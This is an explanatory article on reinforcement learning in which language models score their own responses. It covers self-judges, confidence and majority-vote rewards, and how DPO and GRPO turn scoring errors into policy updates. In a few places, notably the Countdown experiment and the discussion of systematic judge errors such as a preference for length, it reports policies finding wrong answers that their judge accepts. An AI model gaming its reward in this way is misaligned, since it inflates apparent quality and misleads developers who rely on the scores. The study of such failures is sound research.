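# Training a language model on its own scores: errors in self-evaluation and their effect on policy updates

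## What does it mean to train a model on its own scores?

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It produces a response by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, so it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. This distribution is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and learns from the scores it receives. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. Later they have it respond to prompts, give each response a numerical score called a reward, and adjust the model's parameters so that responses with high rewards become more probable. When a model is trained on its own scores, the reward is a self-evaluation, meaning that the model or a copy of it assigns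 the score.

In each round of training, the developers sample several responses from the policy to one prompt, such as a maths problem. The responses differ because sampling is random. The developers compute a self-evaluation for each response and use these scores to update the policy's parameters. The next round starts with the updated policy. No person reads the responses, and no answer key is used, so a mistake in the scoring directly affects the update.

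In the older way of getting a reward, a human annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, which gives a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected response. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that outputs a number r for any response. They fit it so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores. This works well but takes a lot of labour. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands of human labels.

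If a program can check the result of a task, no annotator needs to read the responses. The program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes its limits: every new task still needs its own answer or test, creative writing and open questions may have several good responses and no key, and on tasks at or beyond expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Self-evaluation is meant to provide a score in all these cases, with some extra computation.

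Training a model on its own scores grew out of work on AI feedback. Bai and colleagues had a model choose the better of two responses using about ten written principles, then trained a reward model on those choices for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It found that human raters had no preference between the two methods on summaries and helpful dialogue, and estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. In one experiment, the model that gave the scores and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (the same saved set of parameters), so this was self-evaluation in the strict sense.

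### Three ways to get a score out of the model

The most direct way is to ask. Developers show the model a prompt and a candidate response, and instruct it to grade the response or to choose between two. A policy, or a frozen copy of it, in this role is a self-judge. Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10, and did not simply take the number that the model printed. They read off the probability P(i) that the model gave to each possible rating i and computed the weighted average

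score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10),

which they then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A model that hesitates evenly between 7 and 8 thus gives 7.5 before rescaling. A self-judge can grade anything for which someone can write grading instructions, essays and medical advice included. The practice is current: in *Grad2Reward*, a 2026 paper on open-ended tasks, a small policy that judged itself trained nearly as well as the same policy under much larger outside judges.

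A confidence reward involves no question at all. It uses the probabilities that the model assigned while writing the response. One version is the average log-probability per token,

reward = (1/T) · [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T],

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. A three-token response with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores about −0.14, and one with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 about −0.71, so training favours the first. Other versions measure how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens at each step. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect five such formulas and point to the assumption they share, that higher confidence goes with correctness. Nothing in the formula guarantees it. A high score means that the response is probable under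 the policy, and a model can find a wrong answer very probable.

An agreement reward compares the candidate responses with one another. The developers extract the final answer from each response, treat the most common one as the answer key, and give a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. If five of eight responses to a problem end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, the five that end in 12 receive the reward, whether or not 12 is right. The method works only when a program can extract and compare the final answers. As He and colleagues note, this suits mathematics but excludes many general tasks.

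A separate reward model resembles self-evaluation in one respect, because developers often build it from a copy of the policy's own starting network, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. But the reward model then learns from human comparisons, which carry information that the policy did not supply. An answer key is more independent still, since nothing the policy computes can change it. Self-evaluation lacks any such outside source of information. A model that misreads a problem when solving it may misread it in the same way when grading, and its samples may share the misreading. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors the less it depends on independent evidence.

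### From scores to an update

Developers seldom maximise the reward alone. The standard objective is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ref).

Here π(y) is the probability the policy gives to a response y, and ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log[π(y)/ref(y)] over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to the kind on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety when the policy might otherwise produce only a single high-reward answer.

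The penalty does not correct wrong scores. The policy that exactly maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If one wrong answer gets an undeserved reward of 1 and another gets 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of the first against the second by e^(1/β), which is about 7 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, so these figures are limits rather than forecasts. Some recent papers omit the penalty, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which does so for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

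Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs and needs no reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimal policy around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r(y) = β · log[π(y)/ref(y)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put into the rule for preferences, σ(r(A) − r(B)), that term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss for each pair, which training makes as small as possible:

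loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/ref(rejected)] ).

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The ratios still include the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The size of the step depends on the pair's weight, which grows with how far the policy disagrees with the label. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has weight ½. Later, the weight rises toward 1 for pairs that the policy ranks against the label and falls toward 0 for pairs that it ranks as the label does. This is sensible when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on pairs the policy still gets wrong. But if a self-label is mistaken and the policy comes to favour the truly better response, the weighting strengthens the update toward the worse one.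 The label here is hard, meaning that it treats the chosen response as certainly better, whereas a soft label would give a probability.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, uses the scores themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a way to avoid a second large network that estimates how good a response one should expect. GRPO takes that expectation from the other responses to the same prompt. For response i in a group, the advantage is

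advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

The update weights every token of the response by this advantage, so the response becomes more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The original version sampled 64 responses per question and subtracted the penalty for diverging from the reference model within the objective, with a coefficient of β = 0.04.

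As an example of a scoring mistake, suppose a policy writes four responses to a maths problem, A, B, C and D, and scores them itself as 1, 1, 0 and 0. Only A is correct, so the 1 for B is a mistake. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Correct? | Self-score | Advantage | Advantage with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| B | no | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
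| C | no | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| D | no | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces the wrong answer B as strongly as the right answer A. Because B shares the top score, A's advantage also falls from 1.73 to 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward checkers, states the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. If the judge had accepted all four responses, or none, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

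DPO does no better on the same scores. If the developers randomly pair an accepted response with a rejected one, B is the chosen response in half of the possible pairs, and each of these pairs trains the policy to prefer one wrong answer to another.

### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe a judge that accepts or rejects responses. The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong ones it accepts. In the example, the judge accepted the one correct response and one of the three wrong ones, so its rates for that group are 1 and ⅓. A reliable estimate needs many problems. A score on a scale, such as a rating or a confidence reward, needs a cut-off before the rates apply.

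The difference between the two rates is the judge's discrimination:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a judge accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe a faulty source of rewards. A perfect judge has J = 1, a judge no better than chance has J = 0, and a judge with J below 0 accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. A judge can have high accuracy even when J is 0. If 80% of the responses are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but both its acceptance rates are 1, so its J is 0.

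J is also the quantity that matters for the update. A correct response earns a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the true-positive rate, and a wrong response does so with a probability equal to the false-positive rate, so the average gap between their rewards is J. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any reward that right and wrong responses receive alike. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, for a J of about 0.50. A rule-based comparison with the answer key accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, for a J of about 0.90.

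Two judges with the same J can affect training differently, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, among right responses or among wrong ones, the chance of a false verdict does not depend on the prompt or the response's content, and systematic if it does. Suppose two judges each accept a fifth of all wrong answers. The first chooses at random, independently at each evaluation, while the second accepts exactly those that contain a certain phrase. Their false-positive rates are equal on a fixed set of responses. During training, the first judge's errors average out, and no change in the policy's writing makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. With the second judge, a policy that comes to use the phrase in more of its wrong answers collects more undeserved rewards, and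 the false-positive rate rises.

These errors affect the three forms of self-evaluation to different degrees. A self-judge that samples its verdicts makes some random errors, and averaging several verdicts on the same response reduces them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) averaged three verdicts per response. A confidence reward gives the same number each time for the same model and response, so repeating it doesn't reduce the error. With an agreement reward, more samples can increase the error. For example, if the policy gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a larger group makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

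## How are self-scores turned into training data, and what gains have been reported?

Developers have turned self-scores into preference pairs for DPO and into rewards for GRPO. Yuan and colleagues made such pairs in January 2024, and many later designs extend their method or try to fix it. When responses are graded by another model instead of checked against an answer key, part of the reported gain may come from a bias that the grader shares with the self-judge, such as favouring long responses.

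### The self-rewarding recipe

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, on data from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the responses. They used 3,200 top-ranked examples to teach the model to follow instructions and 1,630 examples to teach it to grade responses. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written verdicts, so they had a model write the verdicts and kept those whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had. Human judgements therefore influenced how the model graded before it began scoring its own responses.

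Each round of self-scoring then has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant examples.
2. The policy samples four candidate responses to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each response out of five, and the researchers average three such grades.
4. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
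5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the resulting policy starts the next round.

The grading instructions use an additive rubric, which gives a response one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality. The self-judge writes a short justification and then the total. The wording of these instructions greatly affects how often the model's rankings match people's. A version of the model that had seen no grading examples ordered 65.1% of response pairs as people had when it used the additive rubric, but only 26.6% when it used a different five-point prompt that described the levels as multiple-choice options.

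Yuan and colleagues found that training on preference pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring response, helped, but adding only high-scoring responses as examples to imitate did not.

The policy went through two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 preference pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. The table shows how the policy changed on three measures. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares the policy's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Agreement is the share of held-out response pairs that the self-judge ranks the same way people did. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems with an answer key.

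| Policy | Win rate (judged by GPT-4) | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K (answer key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Open Assistant data | 9.94% | 78.7% | 60.27% |
| After one round of self-scored pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 59.29% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 57.70% |

The win rate doubled. Three of the authors also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later rounds again did better against a baseline. But the average response became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with higher estimated quality, so some of the gain may be due to longer responses.

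The model also became better at judging responses, mostly through human data. Training on the 1,630 grading examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-scoring added another three points. Training also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and help decide when to stop.

Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell by 2.6 points over the two rounds, and the AlpacaEval win rate did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the Open Assistant prompts contain too little reasoning. They conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They tested only one model in one setting, and the same method later failed on models with 7 billion parameters.

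### Why the gains shrink from round to round

The recipe needs a real difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran it for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the network's internal representations of the two grew more alike. Both responses come from the same policy, so training that improves the chosen responses improves the rejected ones too. Training also tends to make the policy's responses less varied.

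The effect on training follows from the DPO update. For one pair, the update is

β · weight · ( ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ),

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response y fastest, and the weight is the one described earlier. If the two responses are nearly the same to the network, the two directions nearly cancel and little is left of the update. Wang and colleagues prove, under a smoothness assumption, that the size of the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations. The weight can't make up for the loss, since it never exceeds 1.

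A shrinking gap also makes wrong labels more common. Suppose one response is truly better by 0.9 points, and each self-score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The self-judge then ranks the pair incorrectly about 10% of the time. If the true gap falls to 0.1 and the scoring error stays the same, the rate rises to about 44%. Later rounds would produce smaller updates, and the labels behind them would be less accurate.

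Wang and colleagues take the two responses from different stages of training:

- For the rejected response, they sample seven responses from the current policy and seven from the initial one. The current policy scores all fourteen. If the lowest score belongs to the initial model, its response becomes the rejected one.
- For the chosen response, they first train a temporary model on these pairs with DPO, then sample seven responses from it. If the current policy gives one of them a higher score than its own best response, that one becomes the chosen response.

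The current policy then trains on the improved pairs. Because each round involves two stages of training, the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of the original. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges the responses, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.44%, against 19.69% with the original method. On TruthfulQA, which has an answer key and tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model scored 54.43%, 2.66 points more than in the best round of the original. The new method keeps the responses in each pair distinct, but the current policy still does all the scoring, so a systematic error in its verdicts remains in the labels.

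An update can also become small because the weight does. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, studied this in self-play fine-tuning, a related method that always treats a human-written answer as chosen and the policy's own answer as rejected. After the first round, the probabilities of the policy's own answers hardly changed from one round to the next. They attribute this to the policy already separating the two kinds of answer by a wide margin, which leaves little loss to reduce. This explanation can only be partial, because the reference model is a fresh copy of the policy in each round, so every weight again starts at ½, whatever the margin between the answers.

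Their remedy adds random noise to the reference model's outputs for rejected answers. They train the amount of noise to narrow the margin that the policy is trained to widen. They also stopped assuming that the human answer is better, because GPT-4o-mini had rated about 30% of the policy's answers as equal or superior. Instead, they used whichever answer GPT-4o-mini scored higher as the chosen one. Over six benchmarks with answer keys, the average for Zephyr, a 7B model, rose from 58.7% to 61.2%, while ordinary self-play fine-tuning ended near its starting point. The noise helped most in the first round after the warm-up, and the new labels helped most in the next. Because an outside model supplied the labels, the experiment is evidence about stalled updates, not about the accuracy of self-scores.

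### Training the judge as well

The original method trains the policy to write better responses but does not train it further in grading. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) proposed that this limits the gains, and had the model grade its own verdicts. In each round, Llama 3 8B Instruct writes seven responses to a prompt and eleven verdicts on each response. The researchers pick the response whose eleven scores vary most. The same model then compares that response's verdicts two at a time, in both orders, because the order of presentation can affect the result. The researchers use these comparisons to compute an Elo rating for each verdict. The highest-rated verdict becomes the chosen one in a preference pair, and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. In the first two of four rounds, DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of responses, and in the last two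 it uses only pairs of responses.

To keep responses from growing longer, the researchers treated those with similar scores as equally good, then chose the shortest of the best and rejected the longest of the worst. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 and statistically corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. With the same length control but without training the model as a judge, it reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on judge training, which added about four points. Nearly all of that difference appeared in the last round. After three rounds, the win rate was 35.5% with judge training and 34.9% without it.

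The model's grades of its own verdicts don't provide independent information. It preferred longer verdicts, as it had preferred longer responses, and the researchers had to filter out pairs in which the chosen verdict was too long. This kind of training may not correct an error that affects both the verdicts and the comparisons between them.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge without using the judge's own scores as labels. A challenger writes difficult tasks, a solver answers them, and the judge scores the answers. GRPO trains the solver to get high scores and the challenger to write tasks on which the solver scores low. The judge learns from pairs of responses, labelled according to how the system produced them. In some pairs, the solver's answer is labelled better than the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer tasks. In others, the solver answers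 parts of the task separately, the challenger combines those answers, and the result is labelled better than the solver's answer to the whole task at once. The judge starts as a public reward model rather than a copy of the policy, so this is not strictly self-evaluation.

The researchers then used an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge which response in each pair was better. Excluding ties, its judgments matched 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels at first and about 66% later, when harder tasks had narrowed the difference between the two. For labels that favoured a combined answer, agreement was 21.1% in the first round, stayed below half for three rounds, and later reached roughly 70 to 80%. A reasonable-sounding rule can therefore give mostly wrong labels until the policy is good enough for the rule to hold.

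Over ten rounds with a 4B policy, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on eleven benchmarks with answer keys or automatic checks, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on three open-ended benchmarks graded by models. With a frozen judge, scores rose about as fast as the full system's for about three rounds, then levelled off, and the averages ended at 52.7 and 16.4. Training the judge therefore mattered more on the open-ended tasks, where it accounted for 4.4 of the 11.2 points gained. Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its average benchmark score began to fall, and reported the checkpoint before the drop. They therefore used the benchmarks to help select their results, and a developer with no answer key or outside grader wouldn't know when to stop.

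### Using verdicts directly as rewards

GRPO can use a verdict as the reward without building preference pairs. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* on tasks that a program can check, which let them compare self-scores with the truth. A frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged each solution as correct or incorrect. It received only the final solution, so the policy couldn't influence it with persuasive explanations.

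In the Countdown puzzle, the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3 and 7 as (7 × 3) − 2. Checking such an expression is much easier than finding it. With the best of four grading prompts, training on self-scores improved performance by about 20% over the starting model, roughly as much as training on scores from an exact checking program. With the other three prompts, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its self-scores rose and diverged from its true results.

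On simple integration problems, the self-judge accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones. This gives a discrimination J of about 0.8, and the policy kept improving. Some of the accepted solutions that were counted as incorrect may have been correct but in a format that the checking program could not read.

Simonds and colleagues then had the model write its own practice problems. After training on them, it scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which they report as an 8% improvement. They checked the final answers by hand. The exam has only 20 problems, so small differences in score, such as the model's one-point lead over GPT-4o, mean little. The gains levelled off, and the researchers suspect this was because the judge was not updated during training.

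A random reward is a useful control because a model may improve during training for reasons unrelated to the scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) included a random reward and one based on an answer key, and changed only the reward between runs. After 100 GRPO steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 (answer key) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
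| Simpler judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The difference between the calibrated judge and the answer key has a 95% confidence interval from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so the two rewards did about equally well here. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, training with the answer key gave a score of 13.1%, compared with 10.8% for the calibrated judge, but the calibrated judge did better on the 2024 problems. The comparison is about judge models in general, whether or not the judge is a copy of the policy.

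Judging responses to open-ended tasks requires criteria, so *Grad2Reward* uses datasets in which each medical or scientific question comes with its own list of points that a good response should satisfy. A frozen copy of the initial policy decides whether a response meets each point. The method then divides the reward among the response's tokens, giving more to those that had more influence on the judge's verdict. It measures a token's influence by multiplying the token's internal representation by the gradient of the verdict's log-probability. One experiment used a 1.5B policy and varied only the judge. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, graded the final responses.

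| Dataset | Before training | Self-judge, 1.5B | Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | Llama 3.1 judge, 8B | Qwen3 judge, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

The judge's size made little difference compared with the gains from training. The question-specific criteria probably explain part of this, since deciding whether a response mentions a given symptom is easier than deciding whether it is good medical advice. Scores from a second outside grader, from the Mistral family, also rose on all four datasets. Measuring these open-ended results involved no people or answer keys.

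*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of direct verdicts. One of its baselines used a frozen copy of the policy, Qwen3.5-9B, as a judge. The tasks were to explain people's intentions in videos (IntentQA), classify sentiment (MOSEI), detect humour (UR-FUNNY) and respect preferences that a user had stated earlier (PrefEval). In the paper's own method, the same frozen model compared answers in pairs. For each pair, it wrote tests for evidence that would favour one answer over the other, then checked each test against the video or text. The answer with the best balance of evidence received the reward.

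| Benchmark | Measured by | Before training | Direct verdicts | Comparative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA | model judge | 55.25 | 57.33 | 58.48 |
| MOSEI | dataset labels | 64.86 | 67.35 | 70.93 |
| UR-FUNNY | dataset labels | 63.11 | 60.44 | 69.46 |
| PrefEval | model judge | 44.72 | 46.73 | 75.38 |

Training on direct verdicts raised scores by 2 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks but lowered them by 2.7 on humour. Training on comparative evidence gave better results on all four, although its lead on IntentQA was within the variation between runs. When the direct judge had preferred a wrong answer to a right one, comparative evidence reversed the order 43% of the time on UR-FUNNY and 50% on MOSEI. The same model can therefore give a much better or worse training signal depending on what developers ask it to do.

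Self-scores can also supplement a reward from another source. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The main reward comes from the simulation, which reports whether the task succeeded. After each attempt, the policy reviews what it did and lists the steps that neither helped nor followed the plan it wrote at the start. Each listed step loses 0.1 of its reward.

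With a 3B policy, this penalty raised the success rate measured by the simulations from 79.0% to 81.9% on ALFWorld and from 64.0% to 66.7% on WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is no larger than the variation between runs. When the researchers made the agents' plans more varied, adding the penalty raised WebShop success from 64.6% to 73.4%, but ALFWorld success only from 87.9% to 88.6%.

The small weight limits the damage from a wrong self-score when some attempts succeed and others fail, but it gives less protection when all attempts have the same outcome. If four steps have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, GRPO divides by their small standard deviation, and the last step gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if its reward were 0.

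### What laboratories have published about their own models

Two laboratories have described using self-scoring to train large released models, and both combine it with outside information. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described its method in the 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model compares pairs of its own responses against written rubrics, and the resulting ranking supplies the reward. Moonshot AI first used existing preference data to teach the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, the company kept updating the judge on responses to problems that a program could check, so that the judge would apply what it learned to the other tasks.

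DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, describes a reward for accurate self-scores. The developers trained a verifier on an initial set of proofs graded by human experts. The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. The self-assessment part is higher when the policy's score is close to the verifier's, so a policy that gives full marks to a flawed proof loses reward.

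## Where do the errors in a model's self-evaluation come from?

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both used outside information to keep their models' self-scores accurate. Without it, a self-judge can make errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another. Most measurements of these errors come from studies in which a model judged other models' responses, but they are relevant here because a self-judge is the same kind of network given the same kind of prompt.

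### Repeated verdicts on the same response differ

A self-judge samples the tokens of its verdict, so a second verdict on the same response can differ from the first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority verdict. This rate averaged 2.9% for about half of the pairs and 23.6% for the rest. The order of the two responses changed at random between trials, so order effects account for part of the disagreement. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and setting it to zero lowered the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

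Larger judges also vary from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Averaging reduces this variation. Suppose a response has true quality q, and the judge's j-th score for it is

sⱼ = q + b + eⱼ,

where b is a systematic error that recurs every time and eⱼ is a random error with mean zero and variance v. If the random errors are independent, the sum of m of them has variance m·v. Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves v/m. The average of m scores therefore has

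expected squared error = b² + v/m.

Averaging more scores for a response reduces the random error but not the error that all the scores share. In Yagubyan's data, repeated scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If two responses truly differ by 0.36 points and the errors are normally distributed, comparing single scores ranks them in the wrong order 34% of the time. Averaging three scores per response lowers this to 23%, and averaging eleven lowers it to 8%.

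Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated the sizes of both kinds of error. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance due to the judges had four parts:

| What varied | Variance |
|---|---|
| Repeated scores from one judge for one essay | 1,877 |
| A judge's leaning for or against a particular essay | 3,471 |
| A judge's overall severity | 4,048 |
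| A judge's severity on a particular essay question | 245 |

Averaging three scores cuts the first part to 626 and the total from 9,641 to 8,390, a 13% reduction. Averaging more scores cannot bring the total below 7,764 because, as Sunkavalli points out, repetition makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

A judge's severity matters less in training than in marking essays. If a judge scores every response to a prompt 100 points too low, GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group mean, and a preference pair keeps its order. The first two parts remain. They total 5,348, and taking three verdicts reduces that total by 23%. These figures measure differences between the judges, so they leave out any error that all twelve share.

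A judge's overall severity matters when it must accept or reject each response. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays, taking the human scores as correct. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the judge's average error and subtracted it from the judge's scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. A small human-scored sample can correct a judge's overall severity, but not its errors on individual responses.

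Majority voting has a similar limit. If each verdict on a pair is right with probability 0.6, a majority of eleven independent verdicts is right 75% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 25% of the time, so voting makes the error more consistent. Yagubyan found that about eleven votes were enough, on average, to match the judge's own majority over 50 trials with 95% probability, but this measures only the stability of the verdicts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

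### Coarse scales produce ties and clustered scores

A judge limited to whole-number scores often gives two different responses the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had twelve judges rate pairs of responses one at a time, then checked whether the ratings ranked each pair as GPT-4 did. The results for Llama 70B on two scales were as follows.

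| Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The finer scale replaced ties with a preference on 15.4% of the pairs, and about 72% of this net change matched GPT-4's preferred order. Ties remain common in current work. *IdeaReward* (2026) found that judges restricted to integer ratings often tied exactly on more than 40 to 60% of pairs of research proposals.

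Allowing decimals doesn't solve the problem, because models still favor familiar numbers. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for scores between 6.2 and 7.2, and 58.5% of its answers were exactly 7.0, which is 80% of the way up that range. When the range was 1.3 to 2.04, its most frequent score was the maximum. So the choice of range alone can change how good a response appears. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found similar clusters at whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale when models rated the sentiment, toxicity and political leaning of texts.

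Scores that cluster at the top of the scale are especially harmful in GRPO. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, reports that a judge scoring one translation at a time often gives the maximum score. A group in which every candidate gets the maximum provides no training signal.

The direct remedy is the probability-weighted score that Lee and colleagues used. Suppose a judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, and another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most probable rating is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.1 and 4.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that, for general-purpose judges, such scores matched or beat ordinary ten-point ratings in average accuracy on response pairs, by up to five percentage points. The method failed with Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, because Prometheus did not follow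 the new prompt.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combined weighted scores with a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs where separate scores conflicted with a direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. They count a tie in the scores as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so fewer ties would lower the figure even if the judge were no more accurate.

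Finer scores can also add noise to training. As with StraTA's small penalties, GRPO can turn a 0.02-point gap between otherwise equal scores into a large advantage, whereas whole-number scores would have tied. TrustJudge can optionally treat two responses as tied if their scores differ by no more than a set tolerance.

### Order, length and wording change the verdict

The order of two responses can affect which one a judge favours. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured response A in 21 of the 29 pairs, which Yagubyan attributes to a preference for whichever response comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the A responses, so self-preference may explain part of the result. GPT-4.1-mini favoured A in 17 pairs, which is consistent with chance.

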